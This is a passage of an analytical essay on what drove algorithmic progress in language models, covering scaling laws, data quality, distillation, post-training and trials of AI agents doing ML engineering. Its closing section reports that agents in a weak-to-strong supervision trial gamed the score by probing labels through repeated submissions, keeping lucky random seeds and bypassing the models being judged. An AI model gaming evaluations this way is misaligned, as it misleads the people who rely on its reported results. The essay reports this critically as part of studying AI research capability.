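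With the corrected constants, a 35-billion-parameter model could match Chinchilla's loss by training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 per parameter. Training would take 30% more compute. But running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so halving Chinchilla's size saves 70 billion operations per token, and the savings exceed the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. If progress were measured only by training compute, this sensible decision would count as a step backwards. Developers mainly kept Chinchilla's formula, which lets them calculate such trade-offs in advance.

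### What kind of advance it was

One argument for calling Chinchilla a conceptual innovation is that it changed what developers built. Before 2022, they trained larger and larger models, up to the 530 billion parameters of Megatron-Turing NLG, on a nearly constant amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues gave them a reason to build smaller models and to treat text as the scarce input. Doubting the accepted rule also took some independence. Kaplan and colleagues had pointed out that their scaling laws contradicted one another at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days (8.6×10^23 FLOP), give or take a factor of ten, which is close to Gopher's budget. They thought this most likely meant that the laws would break down by that point, and speculated that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Apparently nobody traced the contradiction to how compute was split between model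 size and data before the largest models had been trained.

However, Kaplan and colleagues had already asked the question and used scaling laws to answer it, and Hoffmann and colleagues measured the answer better. Porian and colleagues found that Kaplan's work left a layer uncounted, used too long a warmup and chose settings that suited large models better than small ones, all of which a careful engineer could fix. Hoffmann and colleagues' paper also needed correcting, because it rounded a constant and used a program that stopped early.

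Steven Byrnes gives a third reading in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He counts Chinchilla as the one big exception to his rule that developers keep their settings close to optimal, and suggests two reasons why the correction took so long. The first is that the error mattered little until training runs became huge, and researchers found it fairly soon after that. The second is that finding it required a set of very expensive runs. The first reason holds up well. With the corrected constants, the gain from balancing model size and data is about 10% at 10^21 FLOP, and GPT-3, trained in 2020, is the first prominent model for which the gain would have been large. A balanced run could have matched GPT-3 with about 60% of its compute, and the correction appeared less than two years after GPT-3.

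The second reason is weaker. Porian and colleagues recovered an exponent of 0.50 from models of at most 901 million parameters, and their largest budget was about 2.6×10^19 FLOP, some 20,000 times less than Gopher's. They knew what answer to look for, and a team in 2020 might have stopped tuning once the trend looked clean. Still, researchers in 2020 seem to have lacked careful work on small models more than access to big ones.

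Chinchilla looks most like the correction of an engineering error, and the correction became valuable because budgets grew. An AI system that could only write code and run experiments could probably have carried out every step, including the tuning that Kaplan's team missed. It is much less clear whether such a system would have thought to recheck a result that the whole field was building on, and the correction depended on someone deciding to do so.

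## Whether a gain that grows with compute belongs to the idea or to the compute

Because the gains from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction grow with compute, people cite the same experiments for competing conclusions, which can both be true. Some credit a few ideas with most of the progress, because most of the measured gain disappears without the transformer. Others credit the growth of compute, because the transformer would have been worth much less if training runs had stayed small.

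### A worked example

Suppose an old method scores 20 points on a test when trained with a small amount of compute, and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. A new method scores 30 with the same starting compute and gains 15 points with every tenfold increase. A developer switches to the new method and also uses 10,000 times more compute, which is four tenfold increases.

| | Small compute | 10,000 times more compute |
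|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20 | 60 |
| New method | 30 | 90 |

The score rises by 70 points in total. If the developer changes the method first, the method adds 10 points and the extra compute then adds 60. If the developer increases the compute first, the compute adds 40 points and the method then adds 30. The method gets 14% of the credit in the first case and 43% in the second, although the four scores are the same. Measured as a compute-equivalent gain, the new method matches a 10-fold increase in compute on the small run and a 1,000-fold increase on the large one.

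The whole difference comes from an interaction between the method and the compute. The new method alone adds 10 points and the compute alone adds 40, which makes 50. The other 20 points appear only when the developer makes both changes, and they go to whichever change one counts second. In the scale-invariant case, the new method would also gain just 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, so it would score 70 on the large run and the order would make no difference.

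Researchers in a few fields have run old and new methods on both old and new machines. Ho and colleagues describe one such test of SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. Solvers from 2019 running on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on hardware from 2019. When the two mixed cases are equal, averaging over the two orders assigns half the gain to software and half to hardware, however large the interaction is. For language models, the equivalent of the 60 in the table is an extrapolation from small LSTM runs.

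### Averaging over the orders

In the example, a Shapley average over the two orders credits the method with 20 points, halfway between 10 and 30, and compute with 50, splitting the interaction equally between them.

Ho and colleagues used this average because their fitted equation is nonlinear, so its coefficients do not translate directly into shares. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* had used the same average for image classifiers. There, algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to the later ResNeXt-101, but only 25% from ResNeXt-101 to the much larger BiT-L. Ho and colleagues' main equation assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every size. It therefore leaves out the kind of interaction in the example, where the new method's lead grows with compute, so their average cannot divide that interaction between the method and the compute.

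The average is a reasonable way to divide the credit, because the shares add up to the total and do not depend on which change is counted last. But it splits the 20-point interaction equally only by convention. It also does not predict what would have happened without one of the changes. The Shapley shares are 20 points for the method and 50 for the compute, but the developer would have finished 30 points lower without the new method and 60 points lower without the extra compute.

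The result also depends on how many contributors one counts. Suppose the new method is useless until engineers get it to train stably, so any gain from it requires both the idea and the engineering. Averaging over all six orders of idea, engineering and compute gives the idea 11.7 points, the engineering 11.7 and the compute 46.7. The idea and the engineering together now get 23.3 points, up from 20, although the scores have not changed. They get equal shares because each is useless without the other, so the shares don't show which was harder to produce.

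### Progress against an old baseline

The rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that use the same modern transformer with mixture-of-experts, each trained with more compute than the last. Measured against an LSTM, the series improves by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Measured against a dense transformer, it improves by 0% a year, because they assume that mixture-of-experts halves the compute needed at every scale. Measured against a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule for model size, the rate changes as compute increases.

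The 63% annual gain requires no new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that compute for leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. With the slopes in the current version of their paper, that growth alone would raise the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by 60 to 75% a year. If a developer only bought more chips for five years, its models' advantage would grow more than elevenfold at 63% a year, but training a model as good as today's would still take as much compute as it does now.

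Developers have already replaced their LSTMs, so to save compute next year they have to improve on the transformers they use today. The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM is therefore no evidence that such an improvement exists, though it doesn't rule one out.

Steven Byrnes uses this point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to question the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found. He supposes that transformers are N times more efficient than LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times more efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their runs, he argues, Ho and colleagues' method would record an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025, even though the algorithms had not changed since the switch.

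A commenter on the post doubts that the method would lead to this mistake. If a transformer trained in 2025 did no better than one trained in 2018 with the same compute, then a dataset with enough models of different sizes and dates should show no progress over time. Byrnes replies that he is only saying the procedure's result is easy to misunderstand, not that the procedure is mistaken. The commenter is right in principle, but there is probably too little data to settle the question, because compute and date rose together. Ho and colleagues also tried three versions of their equation with different kinds of scaling exponent, including some that change over time. These versions predicted the performance of models left out of the fit nearly as well as the main equation did. Because the versions perform so similarly, it is hard to tell steady improvement from a single steeper curve combined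 with growing compute budgets.

### Holding compute fixed

Forethought compares the historical gain with the gain the same methods would have produced if training runs had stayed the same size. It uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which put the gain over an LSTM between 2017 and 2025 at about 21,400-fold with compute growing as it actually did. With every run held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is 155-fold. The first row of the table is the same kind of estimate at about 10^15 FLOP, calculated by multiplying the 6.28-fold gain measured in that version by the assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts.

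| Compute per run | Gain, 2017 to 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Held at 10^15 FLOP | About 13 | About 26 months |
| Held at 10^18 FLOP | 155 | About 13 months |
| Growing to 2×10^23 FLOP | 21,400 | About 7 months |

Most of the 155-fold gain still comes from the switch to the transformer. At 10^18 FLOP, the Chinchilla correction adds almost nothing, and mixture-of-experts and the modern refinements together give a gain of about 2.7-fold. If these smaller gains were the only improvements, the doubling time would be between five and six years.

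Forethought's two figures also allow the worked example to be repeated with real numbers. Compute grew by a factor of 200,000, from 10^18 to 2×10^23 FLOP. Algorithms contribute a factor of 155 if counted first, at the lower compute level, and 21,400 if counted last, at the higher one. On a logarithmic scale, that is 23% or 45% of the combined gain, and the Shapley average is 34%. The factor of 155 is the safer estimate, because 10^18 FLOP is only about ten times the largest run in the experiments, while 2×10^23 is about two million times that run. The current version of the paper roughly halves the total for 2023, so the 21,400 would probably fall as well.

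The comparison fixes the size of the training run but assumes researchers would still have invented the same methods. If budgets had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, researchers might have found better methods for small models, or fewer methods overall if Josephson is right that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop.

Whether gains depend on scale matters for proposals to limit training runs. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. The agreement would also restrict research on algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capped run in ten years would be equivalent to one 59,000 times larger today. If efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, the factor would be about 600. Even 600 may be too high for future work on pretraining methods, because the 13-month estimate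 includes the one-time switch from the LSTM. But the estimate leaves out better data and post-training, which a cap on the size of runs would not necessarily stop.

### Removing the idea or the compute

Byrnes thinks that growing compute kept drawing gains from a one-time switch. He guesses that other improvements to the core learning algorithm add up to less than a factor of 10 since 2018. Forethought describes the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper as making a similar argument, that people mistook the transformer's growing lead for a steady supply of new algorithms. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which introduces the research group's own summary of the paper, also suggests that compute may have driven what looks like algorithmic progress.

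But Gundlach and colleagues also describe many years of incremental change followed by larger transitions. On that reading, the credit goes to rare changes of architecture. On either reading, the small refinements they measured contributed little. The disagreement is over how to credit the interaction between the transformer and compute, so it helps to ask what would have happened without each.

Without the transformer, matching a leading model of 2023 would have taken 352 times more compute, according to the current version of the paper. If compute budgets had kept growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, developers would have reached that amount about four years later, around 2027. The delay would have been longer for later models, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Budgets might have grown more slowly, because an LSTM's sequential design makes it harder to spread training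 over many chips, and weaker results would have made larger runs harder to justify. Perhaps nobody would have paid to run the old method with 10,000 times more compute.

However, another team might have invented the transformer a little later. Forethought argues that it could not have stayed undiscovered for long, because by 2026 even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100. If that is right, missing the original invention would have delayed progress only until someone else made it. No experiment can measure how long that delay would have been.

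Without growth in compute, the transformer would still have been a valuable idea. The figures from the first version imply that it needs nearly 60 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^18 FLOP. But at 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size trains a model of about 90 million parameters, smaller than the smallest GPT-2 and nearly 2,000 times smaller than GPT-3. With better algorithms, that model would have matched an LSTM trained with 155 times as much compute. An LSTM trained with 2025 levels of compute would have had 200,000 times as much. On these numbers, losing the growth in compute would have set AI back more than losing the new algorithms, although recent models needed both.

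A forecast depends on which inputs will grow from now on. If AI systems take over research while the supply of chips stays fixed, the historical rate of 21,400-fold in eight years is a poor guide, because much of that gain came from larger training runs and the transformer is already in use. If compute keeps growing, models will improve even without new ideas, but adding the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM as a separate source of progress would count the same improvement twice.

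The most recent evidence suggests that growing compute and a one-time switch cannot explain all of the progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts that scaling up a few innovations may explain much of the measured gain. His best guess is a tenfold gain every year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and he doubts that their algorithms differ enough to account for that. But he also noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A switch made in 2017 gives no further gain when compute stays the same, so something else must have improved. Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

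## Progress that pretraining measurements miss

Most of the estimates so far rest on measurements that barely capture improvements in data. Ho and colleagues, and later Gundlach and colleagues, asked how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss on ordinary text. If a developer adds thousands of worked maths problems to the training data, the model gets better at maths, but it may predict Wikipedia articles no better than before. Teaching a model to follow instructions may not improve those predictions either. The measurements also miss faster code, because it doesn't change the FLOP count.

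In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes sorts progress in language models into five categories. Loss per FLOP is a fairly good measure of one category, improvements to the core learning algorithm, including the architecture and the optimizer. The others are methods that make long texts practical, optimizations for a particular hardware setup, better data, and changes he doesn't consider efficiency gains, such as step-by-step reasoning or image input.

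Progress in handling long texts is the hardest to quantify. The original transformer could in principle process a text of any length, but its memory demands left the processors mostly idle on all but fairly short texts. Multi-query attention eased the problem in 2019 but reduced quality somewhat, and later variants recovered most of that loss. Byrnes thinks this work was probably very important but found no estimate of its value. The variants were design changes, though researchers made them to fix a known memory problem, much as an engineer would.

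### How much comes from better data

Beren Millidge made the best-known case for data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, which came out about two years earlier. He considers their architectures and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included vast amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions designed to resemble the tasks that developers measure. Developers don't test recall of obscure old forum posts, at which Llama 2 is probably still better.

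Millidge admits that he gives no detailed evidence. As a test, he suggests training an old and a new architecture on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website, comes close to this. The experimenters took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than their loss, because loss on any one dataset would have favoured models trained on similar text.

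The newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the two gains combined. The gains seem to overlap a good deal. Independent gains would multiply to about 44, but the improvement measured with both changes together, 1.57 times a year, compounds to only 15 over six years. The experimenters still describe the gains as mostly independent, because a fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores.

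The comparison also favours data in some ways. Every recipe uses a transformer, so the comparison omits the switch from the LSTM. Small models have little capacity to waste on junk, so they benefit more from careful data selection than large ones do. The benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English, reward some kinds of text more than others. The Pile, a mixture that includes patents, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because few of those documents help with such questions. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic and expert-written data, which are a large part of Millidge's argument.

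*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested data alone with more compute. Its 416 experiments, on models with 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, fixed the training recipe at each size of run and varied the dataset. Most of the datasets came from a pool of 240 trillion tokens taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% on the MMLU exam questions after training on 280 billion tokens of the study's best dataset, and 37.3% after training on as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered dataset. With half as much training on the better dataset, the model reached 38.3%, so on this test the choice between two good datasets was worth slightly more than a factor of 2 in compute.

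Their headline figure is larger. Their final model did about as well as Llama 3 8B on an average of 53 tasks, with 6.6 times less compute. This comparison is weaker because the two models differ in more than their data. Meta also trained Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, where each extra token improves a model very little, so matching it with much less compute is easier than the ratio suggests.

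Li and colleagues found these gains mainly by trial and error. A better program for extracting text from web pages added at least 2.5 points to the average score on 22 tasks. The best quality filter was a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, which beat asking a language model whether each document was useful. Human judgements of quality were of little help. The classifier's success depended on which documents it was trained to treat as good. The average score was 41.0 when these were instruction-style answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, but 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles.

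Someone had to think of using Reddit explanations, but the rest of the work is proposing filters, training small models and keeping what works. Commenting on *pretraining progress is mostly data*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt likewise noted that many past data improvements look like something automated researchers could simply test. If most progress was of this kind, it supports the engineering view better than the architecture experiments do.

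### When good text runs out

Li and colleagues found that ten ways of selecting data ranked in nearly the same order in small runs as in larger ones, which suggests that a filter's benefit holds as compute grows. But they gave every run a pool about 57 times larger than the number of tokens it would train on, so even a strict filter left enough text at every size. Runs with much more compute may not have such a large pool, because the web does not grow in step with compute.

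Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested five filters on a fixed pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on the filtered and unfiltered text for many passes. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text. The 330-million-parameter model even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

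Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered data would beat using one standard filter at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate of the largest current training runs. They extrapolate a long way, since their biggest pool held 10 billion tokens. For now, filtering still saves compute. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), a filter clearly improved the scores of models trained on 172 billion tokens. But the sensible amount of filtering probably decreases well before the crossover, and *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) recommends choosing the threshold according to the compute available. A filter's advantage can therefore shrink with scale, unlike the transformer's, which grows.

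Filtering can only select from text that already exists, so companies also pay for new text. Millidge describes doctors and people with PhDs writing questions, answers and examples of their reasoning, and developers building practice environments that copy websites such as Airbnb's. He puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply such data, at around $1 billion each. This is scaling in the sense that companies spend more to get more of an input, which here is expert labour. An AI system that codes well could build many of the environments, but it could replace the doctors only if it already had their knowledge.

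### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

Models can also write training data for other models, as a large "teacher" does for a smaller "student" in distillation. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That looks like a more than 30-fold gain in training efficiency.

The usual accounting counts only the student's compute, so much of the measured saving is compute that someone spent earlier. If training BERT took 100 units, training DistilBERT took 3, but anyone starting from nothing would need 103, plus the compute to run the teacher. A developer who already has the teacher does save compute, and the saving grows if one teacher trains many students. But distillation does not, by itself, let anyone reach a new level of ability. Anson Ho explains in the Epoch AI newsletter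 that a developer whose largest run used 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to get a similar model with less compute, but not to get a better one with another 10^25 FLOP.

Byrnes thinks distillation also explains most of the fall in the price of running a model of a given quality. A commenter objected that inventing distillation should lower the price once, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that improvement in large models is enough to keep the price falling, even if the distillation method stays the same. If next year's teacher model is better, a student with 40 billion parameters may match what took 100 billion this year.

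### Training after pretraining

Learning from human feedback, the technique that turned text predictors into chatbots, is not meant to lower loss on web text. People write good answers and say which of a model's answers they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the original model until it produces answers that the second model rates highly.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute it would take to match the gains from such techniques. They looked for a model that used a technique and beat a larger model without it, then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. For instance, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on benchmarks for maths and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times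 as much compute. Tool use improved Toolformer's translation little or not at all.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; over 130 on some language benchmarks; none on many others | 0.3% | Same |
| Use of tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some benchmarks | 0.1% | Same |
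| Learning from a teacher model | About 10 | 2.5% | Same |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |

Epoch AI summarizes the gains across the full set as usually 5 to 30 times per technique. The figure depends heavily on the test, as the InstructGPT row shows. Training a model only to continue text does little to make it follow instructions, so making the model larger is a very poor way to get it to do so. The estimates are also rough, because Davidson and colleagues took results from other people's papers and did not measure how the gains combine.

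Larger training budgets did not directly produce these gains, since fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The techniques needed ideas, such as learning a model of human preferences, and a lot of work to collect and check examples. But many of the techniques work only in models that are already large. Step-by-step prompting, for example, usually helps bigger models more. Anson Ho thinks both human feedback and the later training for reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

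### Whether reasoning models were a new idea

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths problems with known solutions or coding problems with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, a program marks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Forethought thinks reasoning models were probably the greatest single leap in AI performance in recent years. In an estimate listed by Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) put the efficiency gain of early reasoning models at roughly 10 times on the benchmarks GPQA (hard science questions) and MATH.

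Rewarding a program for success is an old idea, and Go programs had already used it to learn from playing themselves. A language model can learn this way only if it sometimes succeeds. If it makes 64 attempts at a problem, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, there is less than a 1% chance that any succeeds, and the model usually learns nothing. With a 1 in 20 chance per attempt, at least one succeeds 96% of the time. Millidge argues that pretraining on better data moved models from the first situation to the second, and so counts reasoning training as partly a data breakthrough.

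That makes reasoning models look like an old idea that strong base models made workable. Forethought cites several studies consistent with this, in which small models levelled off far below large ones under this kind of training, but it calls the evidence only suggestive. A clean experiment would be hard to design. Reinforcement learning follows a long sequence of data selection and pretraining, any part of which could affect the result, and its main benefit may be on unfamiliar kinds of task, for which there is no agreed measure.

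The gain from reinforcement learning required both the training algorithm and the data. Anson Ho points to work by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which improvements to the algorithm changed the slope of the training curves, so the value of those improvements depended on how much compute was used for reinforcement learning. A commenter on Byrnes's post noted that collections of checkable problems were of no use for this kind of training until someone had invented the method.

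The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute. This suggests the method was not hard to reproduce once people knew it worked, although DeepSeek may have had help from distillation. DeepSeek's result is weaker evidence about how hard the method was to find. It also took a lot of engineering to build the problems, the checkers and a stable training process.

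### Work that saves time without saving FLOPs

Engineers also make the same calculation run faster. Besides FlashAttention and training across many chips, they use low-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in fewer bits. Each kind of saving has a limit, since a chip can't run at more than 100% of its peak speed and a number can't take up less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that engineers might make a hastily written training program 20 times cheaper to run on a given setup, and might still find a threefold saving many months later, but he doesn't believe these savings can keep multiplying year after year.

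A large speedup to one part of a program can also have a small effect overall. FlashAttention makes attention about 3 times faster, according to a commenter on the post. If attention takes 40% of training time, tripling its speed makes the whole run only about 1.4 times faster.

A reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, collects published figures for utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. (The person who posted it says Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of it.) Megatron-LM reached 30% on a single chip in 2019. Google's PaLM reached 46% on about 6,000 chips in 2022, and Llama 4 reached 39% on 32,000 in 2025. The highest figure listed is 55%, so the figures vary by less than a factor of 2.

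Keeping utilization flat is an engineering achievement. Chips spend more time waiting for each other as their number grows, and it takes a great deal of work to keep 32,000 of them as busy as one. Byrnes accepts the figures and interprets them this way. *pretraining progress is mostly data* makes the same point about research on models, much of which kept larger runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. In the statistics, all this work appears as growth in compute, so scale gets some credit that belongs to engineering.

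### GPT-2 for $73

Nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, allows a rare comparison of training costs in dollars. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. Karpathy reports that three hours of training on eight H100 chips, for $73, matched GPT-2's average score on the same 22 tasks that Li and colleagues used. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by half every nine months.

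Byrnes offers a tentative split of the 600. The last column divides the credit by logarithms.

| Source | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimizations | 2.5 | 14% |

Only the hardware factor is based on a measurement, an estimate that computation per dollar rises by 30% a year. Byrnes says he did not check the other factors in detail. The data factor is plausible, because nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, and the tasks test knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the 600 comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

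The experiment on Patel's website is a partial check because nanochat's training run was of a similar size. Li and colleagues' setup needed 26 H100-hours for 2×10^19 FLOP, and nanochat took 24. The experiment's separate gains of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes are close to Byrnes's 8 and 5. But its joint gain of 15 is well below the 40 that his two factors imply, which would leave more of the progress to be explained by optimizations or by changes the experiment didn't cover. Either way, no single innovation stands out, so at this small size, and starting from a transformer, progress looks like the accumulation of modest improvements that the engineering view predicts.

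### Amodei's compute multipliers

Dario Amodei described a similar accumulation at much larger scale in a 2025 essay, which Byrnes quotes. He used the term "compute multipliers" for the many small gains and occasional large ones that leading companies find. A 2020 paper by his team put the gain from algorithms at about 1.68 times a year. He guessed that the rate had since risen to about 4 times a year, a figure that also includes more efficient use of hardware.

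A fourfold gain every year for seven years compounds to about 16,000-fold. Byrnes takes Amodei to mean a gain of at least 3,000-fold and can't account for it, because Byrnes credits improvements to the core algorithm since 2018 with less than a factor of 10. He suspects double counting. For example, a company might have 1,000 chips at 60% utilization, doing the work of 600 fully used chips. It buys 1,000 more, communication problems cut utilization to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company now does the work of 1,200 fully used chips. If it records the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts twice as many chips, it will conclude that its effective compute has tripled, when it has only doubled.

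Commenters defended Amodei in two ways. One noted that he gave 4 as the current rate, not the rate for the whole period, and that more researchers now work on the problem. If the rate rose smoothly from 1.68 in 2020 to 4 in 2025, the total improvement over those five years would be a factor of about 120. Another commenter had assumed that compute multipliers include better data. With both assumptions, Amodei's figure is not far from the factor of 100 that remains in Byrnes's nanochat split once hardware is excluded. Byrnes doubts both assumptions. He thinks easy improvements were more plentiful in 2020, and Amodei's wording doesn't seem to him to include data. He also points out that Amodei knows far more about training language models than he does.

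The reply that collected the utilization figures argues that Byrnes undercounted the innovations. It lists over a dozen methods from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot AI that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, including an optimizer called Muon, which it credits with a factor of about 2. Gundlach answered that his study deliberately stopped in 2023. The reply also notes that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two public model families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark with roughly 10 times less compute, although nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explains the difference. Byrnes suggests that the data might explain it, since Gopher's training collection held about 2.1 terabytes of books, some 20 times more than the collection used for the other two. Unpublished training skill could also explain the gap, and the published results don't separate the two explanations.

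## Trials in which AI agents do the engineering

The evidence so far concerns improvements that people made, usually by writing the code themselves. Developers now also run trials in which AI agents do that work. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor and a command line, over many steps without a person directing each one. Because agents reduce the human work needed to carry out ideas, a trial can show how much improvement follows when people give little guidance. It matters who chose the goal and the measure of success, because choosing them is part of the research.

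### Making a training program run faster

Whenever it releases a model, Anthropic gives it a program that trains a small language model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. The rewritten program must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Anthropic sets both the goal and the measure, and the agent rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Clark, who notes that the program runs on an ordinary CPU, lists the average speedups:

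| Date | Model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52 |

A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster. If each further factor of 4 took as long as the first, a person would need 11 to 23 hours to make it 52 times faster. It would probably take much longer, because people tend to find the easy savings first.

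Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speedup for real training, because the figure depends heavily on how much the starting program can be improved. Large training runs already reach around 40% of their chips' peak speed, so code that does the same arithmetic faster could speed them up by at most about 2.5 times.

Anthropic reports the speedups but doesn't describe the rewrites, so it is unclear whether the agents relied on standard tricks or found new ones. Either way, faster code for the same arithmetic doesn't count in the statistics on algorithmic progress. The trial is good evidence that agents can do one kind of engineering, but it provides almost no information about the gains that Ho and colleagues measured.

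Agents have also improved quickly on two broader tests. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the output. By Clark's account, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 Kaggle machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. In both tests, other people had already made the important choices. Researchers had designed each paper's analysis, and competition organizers had picked the problem and the scoring rule.

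### Training a model for a benchmark

PostTrainBench leaves more decisions to the agent. It gives the agent a small pretrained model, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and one benchmark, such as a set of maths, coding or health questions. The agent has to train the model to score as high as it can on that benchmark, and it decides how to do so.

The best agents in April 2026, which used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 25 to 28% across the models and benchmarks. The versions that the models' own developers had post-trained averaged 51%. An agent can tune for a single benchmark, which should help it, while developers want a model that does well at many things. But the developers probably had far more time and compute. The agents' lower score could therefore reflect limited time and compute, poor execution or poor choices about training, and the average doesn't show which. Anthropic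 has released several stronger models since then, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

### An open problem in AI safety

In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial that left much more room for invention. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents running Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

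The researchers measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 70% using only the weak model's labels recovers half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of them recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

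But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for seven days would work 112. The researchers were also tuning known methods, whereas the agents could devise their own.

People chose the problem, the measure, the models and the datasets. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. When Wen and colleagues assigned no directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own predictions. They improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Agents also did worse with tighter guidance, whether that was a fixed workflow or a starting list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

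The methods the agents found look mostly like new combinations of known techniques. For example, one agent scored each training example largely by whether its label matched those of examples the strong model represents similarly, then trained on the top-scoring half. This recovered 75% of the gap. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", though they describe most of the others as simple and intuitive.

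The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Because they could submit answers as often as they liked and see the score each time, agents learned correct labels by changing one uncertain answer and checking whether the score rose. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. On a coding dataset, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which bypassed both the weak and the strong model. The 97% may therefore include some fitting to the test.

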